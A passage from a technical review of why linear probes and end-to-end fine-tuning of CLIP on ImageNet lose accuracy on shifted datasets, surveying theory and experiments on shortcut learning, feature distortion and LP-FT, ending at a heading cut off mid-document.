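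The method assumes that shortcuts are high-variance features. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that negation words may be an exception. Whitening can also amplify directions that contain mostly noise, so they estimate the variances in a way that limits this.

Holstege and colleagues used ImageNet only to pretrain the ResNet-50 for the two image benchmarks, and did not test whitening on ImageNet classification or any of its shifted datasets. They fine-tuned the network on each benchmark before fitting the probe, so the cues may have become more prominent in its features than in those of a frozen, general-purpose encoder. Nobody appears to have checked whether backgrounds and other likely shortcuts lie along high-variance directions of CLIP's features.

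#### Choosing the penalty by ImageNet accuracy

The usual way of choosing the penalty can increase reliance on a cue. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study linear regression in which the label depends only on the core features and label noise. To measure reliance on the cue, they in effect keep the blue background of a boat photograph, replace the boat with an unrelated object, and calculate how strongly the model's output still varies with the original label.

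A linear classifier trained with more examples than features and no penalty on its weights has, on average, zero reliance on a spurious cue such as the background. A penalty shrinks the weights on the core features, so they predict less of the label, and the classifier can use a correlated background to make up some of the difference. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest loss on new data from the training distribution lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the spurious cue.

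Radford and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy on held-out ImageNet images, so the result is relevant to their procedure. But Bombari and Mondelli analyse squared loss and Gaussian features, and they assume that the number of examples is proportional to the number of features. CLIP's probe had about 1,250 training images for each of its 1,024 features. With so much data the best penalty should be weak, so this effect is probably smaller for the full probe than for the few-shot ones.

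### Shortcuts when the core feature would be enough

The cue in the first example helps because the core feature is noisy. In many image datasets, though, the object's shape should be enough to determine the label. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why classifiers use backgrounds even when shape is enough.

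They deliberately made the task easy. The core features determine the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The cue takes only two values, is independent of the core features within each class, and has its own coordinate. Linear heads still used the cue, for two separate reasons.

One reason, which they call geometric skew, concerns the max-margin classifier. On the image data they examined, fitting more examples with the core features alone required larger weights. Let ‖w_all‖ be the size of the weights needed for the whole training set, and ‖w_min‖ the size needed for only the minority of images in which the cue points to the wrong class. A head can fit everything with the core features, at a cost of ‖w_all‖. Alternatively, it can use the cue for the majority and the core features for the minority, which is cheaper if the minority is small. With R = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖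 and cue values of ±1, the weight on the cue satisfies

1 − 2√R ≤ w_cue ≤ 1/R − 1

If R = 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an image's margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any image that was at the required margin of 1. If R = 0.9, the weight on the cue is at most 0.11.

The other reason, statistical skew, arises because training stops after a finite time. At the first step of gradient descent, every image has about the same influence, so a cue that matches the label in 90% of images immediately gains weight. Later steps remove this weight slowly, even in datasets where the max-margin classifier would not use the cue. The cue's share of the score shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, so the share left at t = 1,000 takes until about t = 1,000,000 to halve.

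Statistical skew matters less for a probe trained close to the minimum of its loss, as is usual for logistic regression on frozen features. It could matter more for heads trained for a fixed number of epochs, such as those on the BiT models. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that linear heads do not rely on the cue in these easy tasks if neither skew is present, so a correlation in the training data does not guarantee a shortcut once the core features are good enough.

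#### Large cues and noise

Geometric skew depends on how the core features of real images are arranged. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a large cue can have the same effect even when the core feature equals the label y exactly. In its example, the cue takes the values ±B and matches the label in 90% of training examples, and the remaining features are noise. With B = 10, 300 features and 1,000 training examples, the fitted head classified every training example correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the cue matched the label only 10% of the time, although the core feature alone would have given 100%.

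The explanation again depends on weight size. Because the cue is large, a small weight on it gives most examples a comfortable margin. The head must still fit the leftover examples, where the cue is wrong, and it can do so by adding to its weights the sum of their noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. This sum contains each leftover example's own noise vector, so that example's margin grows in proportion to the number of features d. For any other example, the random products largely cancel, and their sum grows only as √d. The head can therefore memorise the leftover examples without disturbing the rest, using smaller weights overall than it would need to rely on the core feature.

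Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin head depends more on the cue than on the core feature if the leftover group contains fewer than a tenth of the examples, there are enough features relative to that group's size, and B is large enough. This can happen even with fewer features than training examples. But if every example must have the same margin, instead of only a minimum margin, the head uses only the core feature. Whitening encourages more equal margins. Holstege and colleagues show that a max-margin head on whitened features minimises the average squared margin, which discourages margins larger than necessary.

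#### Many features and a noisy core

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, study the harder case where the core feature is noisy and the cue is clean but sometimes wrong. They add enough noise features for a linear head to fit all n training examples. A head that relies on the core feature has to memorise the fixed share of examples in which noise makes that feature wrong. A head that relies on the cue has to memorise only the n_min examples in which the cue is wrong. The squared size of the weights grows with n in the first case and with n_min in the second, so the max-margin classifier uses the cue when n_min is much smaller than n.

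Their theorem assumes that the cue matches the label in at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples, along with several conditions on the noise. Under these assumptions, a head with enough noise features misclassifies at least two-thirds of its worst group, while a head without noise features can keep that error below a quarter if training gives extra weight to the minority groups.

In a related experiment on Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues passed images through a frozen ResNet-18, applied random projections to its features, and fitted logistic regression with extra weight on the minority groups. With 90 projections, the classifier misclassified 26.6% of its worst group. Classifiers with enough projections to fit every training image misclassified at least 42.4%, even though their average accuracy was higher. Without the extra weight, worst-group error was high for every number of projections.

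Puli and colleagues found that a linear head can learn shortcuts even without more features than training examples, whereas Sagawa and colleagues needed the extra features. In Puli and colleagues' setup, the core feature predicts the label perfectly, so some linear head can always fit the training data and the max-margin argument applies. Sagawa and colleagues used a noisy core feature, so the head can fit the data perfectly only by memorising examples, which requires the extra features.

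CLIP's full ImageNet probe is very unlikely to fit its training data perfectly, because it has only 1,024 features for 1.28 million images, and some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", show the same things. The three max-margin arguments assume a perfect fit, so they apply to this probe only by analogy. They apply better to the one-shot probe, because 1,000 images are easy to separate with 1,024 features. The information that a cue adds and the effect of a fixed L2 penalty are more relevant to the full probe, since neither mechanism requires a perfect fit.

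How a linear head is fitted also affects how well it does under shift. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares two ways to fit one: logistic regression and linear discriminant analysis, which models how the features are distributed within each class. On simulated data with a strong cue and a moderate amount of noise, logistic regression was more accurate on the training distribution and discriminant analysis was more accurate under shift. In other settings, one method was better on both. CLIP's two heads show the same kind of crossover, though its zero-shot head does not model ImageNet's features.

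### What the theory leaves open

These models show that shortcuts would produce the observed pattern, but some versions of the pattern can arise without shortcuts, so the models do not establish that shortcuts caused it.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, a 2021 study of how accuracy on shifted data tracks ordinary accuracy, the features of each class form a round Gaussian cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the class averages by α, multiplies the noise by γ, and moves the averages in a random direction. For any linear head chosen independently of that direction, and with many features,

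Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy)

If α = 0.7 and γ = 1, raising reference accuracy from 84.1% to 92.1% raises shifted accuracy from 75.8% to 83.9%. Every head is less accurate under shift even though no feature works only in the training dataset, so a gap between the two accuracies is not evidence of shortcuts.

In this model, shifted accuracy never falls as reference accuracy rises, so the model cannot directly explain the probe's losses. But *Accuracy on the Line* also points out that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which would place a pretrained model above the line. Fitting a new head to ImageNet alone could discard that information.

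A second version of the cow and camel example shows how. It keeps the core feature c but replaces the pasture with a feature o that responds to the outline of a drawn animal. In a dataset of drawings, o = y + noise. In ImageNet's photographs, o is only noise. A zero-shot head trained on both kinds of image gives c and o equal weight, and scores 76.0% on ImageNet and 92.1% on the drawings. A probe fitted to ImageNet drops o, because o does not help on photographs, and scores 84.1% on both datasets.

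| Explanation | ImageNet before | ImageNet after | Shifted before | Shifted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The probe adds a shortcut | 84.1 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| The probe drops a useful feature | 76.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 84.1 |

Both explanations produce a gain of about eight points on ImageNet and a loss of about eight under shift. The second involves no shortcut, but it fits the loss on ObjectNet less well. An L2 penalty would strengthen the effect it describes, because features that matter mainly for drawings probably vary little among photographs, and using low-variance features takes large weights, which the penalty discourages. A preference for high-variance features can therefore reduce robustness even if none of those features is a shortcut.

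Shortcuts alone may not be enough to make shifted accuracy fall as ordinary accuracy rises. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Sanyal, Hu and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on satellite images after making the geographic region predict the label. Among networks that fitted the training data perfectly, those with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy. The relationship reversed only when the researchers mislabelled many of the training images and the networks memorised the wrong labels.

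A linear probe has little capacity to memorise ImageNet's many wrong labels. However, Sanyal and colleagues compared networks that had all trained on data containing the cue. CLIP's zero-shot head never trained on ImageNet, so replacing it with a probe could introduce a cue that the zero-shot head had not used. Sanyal and colleagues' result therefore casts doubt on the shortcut explanation but does not refute it.

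We can't tell from accuracy on whole datasets whether a head has started using the pasture or stopped using the outline. One way to find out is to change only the background of a photograph, which would change the head's score in the first case but not in the second.

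## Why training all the weights can do further damage

End-to-end fine-tuning lowered the average accuracy of CLIP's largest model on shifted datasets by four points more than a linear probe did, so changing the features apparently does additional harm. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues give the best-known explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They argue that training changes the features of images like those in the training set more than it changes the features of other images. The head adapts to the changed features and then does badly on images whose features have changed less.

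### Feature distortion in a linear model

Kumar and colleagues replace the image encoder with a matrix B, which turns an input x of d numbers into k features, and put a linear head v on top:

f(x) = vᵀBx

Training minimises the squared error ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², where the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs. On both training and shifted data, the correct outputs come from a model of the same form, with features B* and head v*. Pretraining has found features B₀ close to B*, but the head starts at random values or zero.

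The gradient that changes the features is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

The bracket contains the errors on the training examples. A random head makes large errors, so the gradients to the features are large early in training. If a direction u is at right angles to every training input, then Xu = 0, so the gradient times u is also zero and Bu never changes. The features therefore change only along directions present in the training data, and a single head then has to work with both changed and unchanged features.

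An invented example with one feature and two inputs shows the result. Let f(x) = v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and let the correct output be 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, so a head of v = 2 would give the correct output for every input. In every training example, x₂ = 0. A linear probe changes only v, which reaches 2. End-to-end fine-tuning changes both v and b₁ until vb₁ = 2, and with very small steps b₁² − v² keeps its starting value.

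| Method | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | – | – | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Linear probe | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| End-to-end from v = 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.29 |
| End-to-end from v = 1.8 | 1.85 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.85 |

All three trained models fit the training data perfectly. End-to-end fine-tuning gets the second input wrong because it fits the training data partly by increasing b₁ instead of changing v enough. With a better starting head, the features change less during training.

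#### The theorem

The general result assumes that the training inputs span only m directions, with m < d − k, and that the shifted data vary in every direction. It also assumes that every combination of the pretrained features depends partly on directions missing from the training data. A number c, the cosine of an angle between subspaces, measures this dependence and must be above zero. At every moment of end-to-end fine-tuning, the error on shifted data then satisfies

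√L_shift ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ is the smallest mean square of the shifted data along any direction, w* = B*ᵀv* is the correct set of overall weights, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The quantity φ² = |(v₀ᵀv*)² − (v*ᵀv*)²| is large when the starting head v₀ is far from the correct head v*. With good features and a poor starting head, the right-hand side is positive, and stopping early cannot bring the error below it. This is because a head still far from v* makes errors along the missing directions, while moving the head close to v* also changes the features along the training directions, which causes errors along those directions.

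Under similar conditions, a linear probe on perfect features has no error on shifted data. If the features are imperfect, end-to-end fine-tuning does better than the probe on the training distribution because it can correct them. The trade-off therefore occurs in this model even without shortcuts.

This argument applies to ImageNet only by analogy, because ImageNet's training images probably leave no direction of pixel space completely unused. There are 1.28 million of them, and a 224×224 colour image has only about 150,000 numbers.

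### Ten shifts and a two-stage remedy

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten shifts. For four, they trained CLIP's ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-A. For the other six, they used ResNet-50 networks and smaller tasks, such as classifying satellite images of Africa and Europe after training on North America. On average, end-to-end fine-tuning was more accurate than the probe in distribution (85.1% versus 82.9%) but less accurate out of distribution (59.3% versus 66.2%).

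Three datasets account for most of the 7-point gap. The probe led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 each on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but by only about one point on average over the other seven. End-to-end fine-tuning was better on ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, which closely repeat the original datasets. It was also better under a larger shift, by 71% to 66%, when the researchers used a network with worse pretrained features. Both exceptions fit the theory, which requires good features and a large shift. The probe still led by 67.1% to 61.3% when the researchers used the shifted test data to choose when to stop training.

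If a poor starting head causes the distortion, fitting the head first should reduce it. Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) fits the head before training all the weights. Its accuracy averaged 85.7% in distribution and 68.9% out of distribution, better than linear probing or fine-tuning alone.

The researchers also measured how far each image's features moved. On Living-17, a task with 17 groups of animals, end-to-end fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for in-distribution images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. LP-FT moved them by 0.0011 and 0.0009. The features of in-distribution images moved farther, as the theory predicts, but the difference is small. In the linear model, features along the missing directions do not move at all, but in end-to-end fine-tuning on Living-17, the features of shifted images moved 89% as far as those of in-distribution images.

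On ImageNet, LP-FT and plain fine-tuning differed in more than the starting head. LP-FT's second stage used learning rates ten times lower and half as many epochs. Kumar and colleagues did not find their comparisons particularly sensitive to the learning rate. But Wortsman and colleagues found that changing the learning rate could shift the same encoder's accuracy on shifted datasets by 8 points, so gentler training may explain part of LP-FT's advantage.

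### Where the account falls short for CLIP

Feature distortion can explain only the damage that end-to-end fine-tuning adds to the linear probe's own loss of robustness, because training a probe leaves the features unchanged. In Kumar and colleagues' model, a probe on perfect features loses no robustness. The model assumes that the same head is correct for training and shifted data, which rules out shortcuts. It also assumes that every feature varies in the training data, which rules out features that matter only for drawings.

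Even there, the account needs adjustment, because researchers usually start CLIP's fine-tuning from the zero-shot head. This head already classifies most ImageNet images correctly, so it sends smaller errors into the features than a random head would. In the two-input example, fine-tuning from v = 1.8 ends with an output of 1.85 for the second input, which is worse than the probe's 2.00 but better than the initial 1.80. Distortion in this example only limits the improvement outside the training data, whereas fine-tuning made CLIP less accurate there than it was before.

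Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, tested the effect of the starting head on CLIP directly. They trained on ImageNet and averaged accuracy over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet Sketch:

| Method | ViT-B/16: ImageNet | ViT-B/16: shifted | ViT-L/14: ImageNet | ViT-L/14: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.8 |
| Linear probe | 78.6 | 54.4 | 83.0 | 67.4 |
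| End-to-end from a head of zeros | 83.1 | 55.6 | 86.2 | 68.2 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 53.3 | 84.5 | 64.5 |
| End-to-end from the zero-shot head | 82.8 | 57.1 | 85.4 | 68.6 |

Starting from the zero-shot head gave the best accuracy on shifted datasets, which fits the theory, but LP-FT did worse than starting from a head of zeros, which doesn't. The features of shifted images also moved at least as far as those of ImageNet images, whereas Kumar and colleagues measured the reverse on most of their datasets. The linear probe lost more shifted accuracy than end-to-end fine-tuning from the zero-shot head, so training all the weights did no further damage in these runs.

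Results for LP-FT vary across other studies. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) report that it averages 60.5% over five shifted datasets with ViT-B/16, compared with 58.7% for the zero-shot classifier, 57.2% for a probe and 54.8% for end-to-end fine-tuning from the zero-shot head. *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) reports LP-FT accuracy 0.7 to 1.1 points above zero-shot accuracy on five CLIP encoders, while *Fast Trainable Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2023) reports it 2 points below zero-shot accuracy on one encoder.

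Training settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Goyal and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, while Nam and colleagues used a single rate for these comparisons. Starting from an uninformative head, ViT-B/16 scored 52.4% on ImageNet-R in Kumar and colleagues' experiment and 64.2% in Nam and colleagues', although its ImageNet accuracy differed by only 1.4 points. The second stage of LP-FT raised average shifted accuracy by 3.3 points over the probe in Goyal and colleagues' experiments and lowered it by 1.1 points in Nam and colleagues', so changing CLIP's features on ImageNet can evidently either raise or lower accuracy under shift.

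Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the connection between CLIP's image and text encoders. They measured how much fine-tuning changed the similarity between images and 10,000 random strings of text. Across several fine-tuning methods, smaller changes went with a smaller gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted datasets. This is only a correlation, and a model that changes less in any respect will tend to keep more of its original behaviour.

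### Lost classes and miscalibrated scores

End-to-end fine-tuning can cause a large loss of accuracy without making the features worse. *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated* (Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on half the classes of ImageNet-R or ImageNet Sketch, then tested it on all the classes in the same style. Averaged over the two datasets, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes used in fine-tuning and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the classes left out.

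The researchers tested the features separately by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, computed from held-out images. Fine-tuning raised this accuracy from 32.5% to 50.5% on classes absent from the fine-tuning data, so it had improved the features even for those classes.

The fault was in the scores. For an absent class c, the model's probability splits into two factors:

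p(c | x) = p(absent | x) · p(c | x, absent)

The second factor, which separates the absent classes from one another, stayed the same or improved. The first factor fell sharply because training raised the scores of the fine-tuned classes relative to all the others. Adding one constant to every absent class's score brought accuracy on those classes back to 47.6%, while accuracy on the fine-tuned classes was still 73.6%. Mai and colleagues chose that constant using the test data. Two ways of estimating it without absent-class images gave 30.5% and 54.0% on the absent classes, both well above the uncorrected 3.5%.

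This remedy does not apply directly to the usual CLIP experiment. ImageNet training includes all 1,000 classes, so no absent group needs its scores raised, and adding the same constant to every score would not change any prediction. ImageNet training might still make a model favour certain classes on drawings, but correcting that would take a separate constant for each class, which these experiments did not test. Mai and colleagues also fine-tuned on renditions and sketches and tested on the same styles, whereas CLIP loses accuracy on styles missing from the fine-tuning data.

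Their test of the features could still be used here. Someone could fit a new head on labelled ImageNet-R images for both the end-to-end fine-tuned CLIP encoder and the original one. If the fine-tuned features did as well as the original ones, the loss on ImageNet-R would come from a poor match between features and head, not from worse features.

### Recent work on feature change

Onda and colleagues found some evidence of such a mismatch in newer CLIP-style models. The further an encoder's weights moved after its best checkpoint on held-out data, the more accuracy it tended to lose on that data. In one run they examined closely, images became more similar to the correct description but even more similar to a competing one. The image features alone still separated the classes well.

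A theoretical result suggests why LP-FT may not prevent distortion. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a nonlinear network that must learn one new feature while keeping those it already has. The initial probe gives the old features the wrong weights because they have to compensate for the missing one. When end-to-end training begins, the head readjusts, and the old features change with it. In a simulation with 20 old features, LP-FT distorted them about as much as ordinary fine-tuning did, while training the head much faster than the features caused almost no distortion. Boursier and Flammarion did not test on shifted data, so their result is about preserving features, not robustness itself.

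Better pretrained models may also lose more robustness when all their weights are trained. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, fine-tuned models on one of eight small ImageNet variants and tested them on the other seven. CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned images, were the most robust before fine-tuning but became less robust than models pretrained on much smaller datasets. Linear probing preserved their robustness best. For a model pretrained only on ImageNet, end-to-end fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the other variants by 1.3 points and linear probing raised it by 0.7. This fits Kumar and colleagues' condition that end-to-end fine-tuning does worse than linear probing only when the pretrained features are good.

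*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that keeping a model close to its pretrained state, by preserving its weights, features or class scores, does not improve accuracy on shifted data for every architecture. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) argues that a robust model must also have features that are stable between training and shifted data, and a loss that changes little when its weights change slightly.

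## Direct tests for shortcuts in ImageNet-trained classifiers

Researchers can find out which cues a classifier uses by testing it on images that contain a suspected cue without the object, or the object without the cue. These tests leave little doubt that ImageNet contains shortcuts that classifiers can use. It is harder to tell whether fine-tuning on ImageNet makes a pretrained model rely on them more, because that requires testing the same encoder before and after fine-tuning.

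### Cues that can replace the object

About 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues collected photographs that showed bird feeders but no hummingbirds, and that four ImageNet classifiers all labelled as hummingbirds. Some of these photographs showed bees, which have their own ImageNet class. The classifiers also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas.

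The researchers looked for such cues in a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, because the features of such networks are easier to interpret. Apart from a constant, a class score is a sum of products wⱼφⱼ(x), where φⱼ(x) is the j-th feature of image x and wⱼ is the class's weight on it. They computed these products for every training image of a class and used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which they vary. Each component contributes separately to the class score. If a component contributes a lot and the images that activate it most all show bird feeders, the classifier is probably using the feeder to recognize the class. One researcher inspected ten components for each class and a second checked every component marked as spurious, which left 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

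Their test set, Spurious ImageNet, covers 100 of these features, with 75 photographs of each feature without the object. For hummingbirds, for example, the score is the probability that the classifier assigns a higher hummingbird probability to a random validation image of a hummingbird than to a random image of the feature alone. A classifier that ignored the feature should score close to 1. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.63 and 0.88.

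These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers kept an image only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers mislabelled it. ImageNet-A has a similar bias. But a classifier with a high score can still make these mistakes. One network scored 0.93 on the quill class and still labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting as quills.

### A watermark that means "carton"

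Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that many of ImageNet's training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, often the name of a carton factory. To test whether classifiers use the watermark as a cue, they added a similar transparent one to every ImageNet validation image and called the result ImageNet-W.

The watermark lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Averaged over all images, the model's predicted probability of "carton" rose by 7.6 percentage points. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across the models in the main comparison.

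Only part of this drop comes from the shortcut, because writing across an image can also hide the object. When the researchers used the English word "shortcut" instead of Chinese characters, the ResNet-50 still lost 6.4 points, but its carton accuracy rose by only 8 points. The rise in carton predictions is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the total drop.

This shortcut can't explain why ImageNet training raises ImageNet accuracy, because none of the carton images in the original validation set has the watermark. The ResNet-50 classified only 48% of those images correctly. Backgrounds are a more likely explanation, since they help on validation images too.

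### Backgrounds, size and position

In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested for shortcuts without altering images or collecting new ones. They identified 630 spurious features in 357 ImageNet classes, such as water for otters, and ranked each class's images by how strongly these features appeared. All 89 models they tested were 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the ten validation images in each class with the weakest spurious features than on the ten with the strongest. The same classes tended to have large gaps in different models, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that the gaps depend more on the training data than on the architecture.

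Zero-shot CLIP was more accurate on the images without cues than expected from its accuracy on the others. (The paper's introduction contradicts these results by listing CLIP as the most biased model.) However, a photograph of an otter on land may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an unusual pose.

Label conventions also affect the ranking. In about 16% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. On images of car wheels, their accuracy was 54 points lower when the car body was most visible, presumably because they named the car instead. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the images with the strongest cues contained several labelled objects.

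A classifier may rely more on the background when the object is small or off-centre. *Corner Cases* (2025) tests this with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, which pastes resized objects into the centre or corner of an image from which the original object has been removed. In one version, a ResNet-50 that classified 80.2% of ordinary images correctly scored as follows:

| Object size | Centre, original background | Corner, original background | Centre, random background | Corner, random background |
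|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 pixels | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| 84 × 84 pixels | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 56 × 56 pixels | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

Changing the background behind a large central object lowered accuracy by 17 points, compared with 34 for a small one. Position mattered much less, except for the smallest objects. Some of the loss comes from imperfect cut-outs, particularly of thin objects such as insects. The results would matter most for shifted datasets with small objects, and less for ObjectNet, where the objects are largely centred.

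### The same networks before and after ImageNet training

Neuhaus et al. and Li et al. each report part of the comparison between a zero-shot head, a linear probe and end-to-end fine-tuning, but neither tested the same encoder in all three ways.

The appendix of *Spurious Features Everywhere* gives scores for 14 networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, before and after fine-tuning on the standard ImageNet. Twelve of the scores fell, by 0.013 to 0.047. The two Swin networks improved, although the paper's text says that they got worse. For five networks, the appendix also includes a version trained only on the standard ImageNet:

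| Network | Trained only on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | The same, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.802 | 0.939 | 0.892 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.943 | 0.910 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.846 | 0.919 | 0.892 |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.929 | 0.893 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.917 |

Fine-tuning removed 17% to 46% of these networks' advantage over the versions trained only on ImageNet. The main paper discusses only the ViT-B and concludes that fine-tuning "does not hurt much", but the ViT-B lost the smallest share of its advantage among the five networks.

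Some of this loss may occur even if the network doesn't rely more on the cue. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags and flagpoles, while standard ImageNet has only flagpoles. Suppose a picture of a flag gets a score of 5 for "flag", 3 for "flagpole" and the equivalent of 1 for all other classes combined. The softmax then gives "flagpole" a probability of 12%. Deleting the flag class raises that probability to 88%, even though the flagpole score is unchanged. This comparison therefore can't distinguish learning a shortcut from losing an alternative class. Comparing CLIP's two heads would avoid the problem, since both choose among the same 1,000 classes. The appendix includes versions of CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, with scores up to 0.912 for a ViT-L/14, but no zero-shot version.

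Li and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP but didn't train a linear probe on it. Their only encoders with both a linear probe and an end-to-end fine-tuned version come from SWAG, a family pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. The table gives the rise in accuracy on the carton class when the watermark is added, the drop in accuracy when an object's background comes from a random class instead of its own, and the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-R on the classes the two datasets share.

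| Encoder and training | ImageNet accuracy | Carton rise | Background loss | Drop on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG ViT-B/16, linear probe | 81.9 | 18 | 10.4 | 19.8 |
| SWAG ViT-B/16, end-to-end | 85.3 | 24 | 4.4 | 29.6 |
| SWAG ViT-L/16, linear probe | 85.1 | 6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| SWAG ViT-L/16, end-to-end | 88.1 | 20 | 2.9 | 12.3 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, linear probe | 85.7 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| SWAG ViT-H/14, end-to-end | 88.5 | 18 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
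| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.6 | 12 | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The linear probes relied on backgrounds more than twice as much as the end-to-end models did, yet they lost less accuracy on ImageNet-R. Greater reliance on backgrounds therefore apparently doesn't explain why end-to-end fine-tuning does worse on renditions. In the watermark tests, the end-to-end models showed more reliance than the linear probes. But ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the differences of 6 to 14 points come from three to seven images.

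Zero-shot CLIP lost 3.7 points from a mismatched background, while the SWAG probe of similar size lost 7.3. If fitting a probe to CLIP increased its background loss by the same 3.6 points, the increase would be about as large as the probe's 3.8-point loss on ObjectNet. This comparison is only suggestive because the two encoders had different pretraining. An ordinary ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet lost 6.5 points, so the SWAG probe's reliance on backgrounds is close to normal for a classifier trained on ImageNet, and zero-shot CLIP's is unusually low.

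### Text-derived and trained heads on the same CLIP features

*From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the central case directly. On four CLIP encoders, the researchers compared heads derived from text with linear classifiers trained on the frozen image features, testing both on images likely to fool one or the other.

They found many of these images with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Each direction tends to respond to one recognisable pattern. They estimated a direction's contribution to a class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. They then looked for images that CLIP confidently assigned to a class they didn't show, and in which some direction contributed far more than usual for that class. They inspected the results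 by hand, identified more than 220 failures, and added 50 of the cues from Spurious ImageNet.

The text-derived heads were more robust to spurious visual cues than the trained classifiers, as the usual explanation predicts. But they were considerably worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", and images that contained written words. Replacing the text head with a trained classifier therefore seems to correct these errors but add errors from spurious cues. Correcting the errors from ambiguous names would raise ImageNet accuracy without any shortcut, while relying on new visual cues could lower accuracy on other datasets.

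The way the images were chosen favours different heads in different tests. Neuhaus and colleagues had selected theirs because classifiers trained on ImageNet got them wrong, which puts the trained heads at a disadvantage. The other failures were found by searching for mistakes by the text-derived heads, which puts those heads at a disadvantage. The scores also measure how well a classifier separates true images of a class from chosen distractors, so they don't translate into points of accuracy on ImageNet-R or ObjectNet.

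A medical example in the same paper gives clearer causal evidence. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the frozen features of a CLIP model adapted to skin images. Two of the most influential feature directions responded to a red or pink tint in the background. When they added red to the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. They then trained a second classifier after adding random amounts of the red direction to the features, so that the tint no longer predicted the label. Adding red to the test images lowered this classifier's melanoma accuracy by about 5 points instead of 21. A linear head on frozen CLIP-style features can therefore learn a strong shortcut, and changing how the head is trained can remove most of it.

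### StarFT

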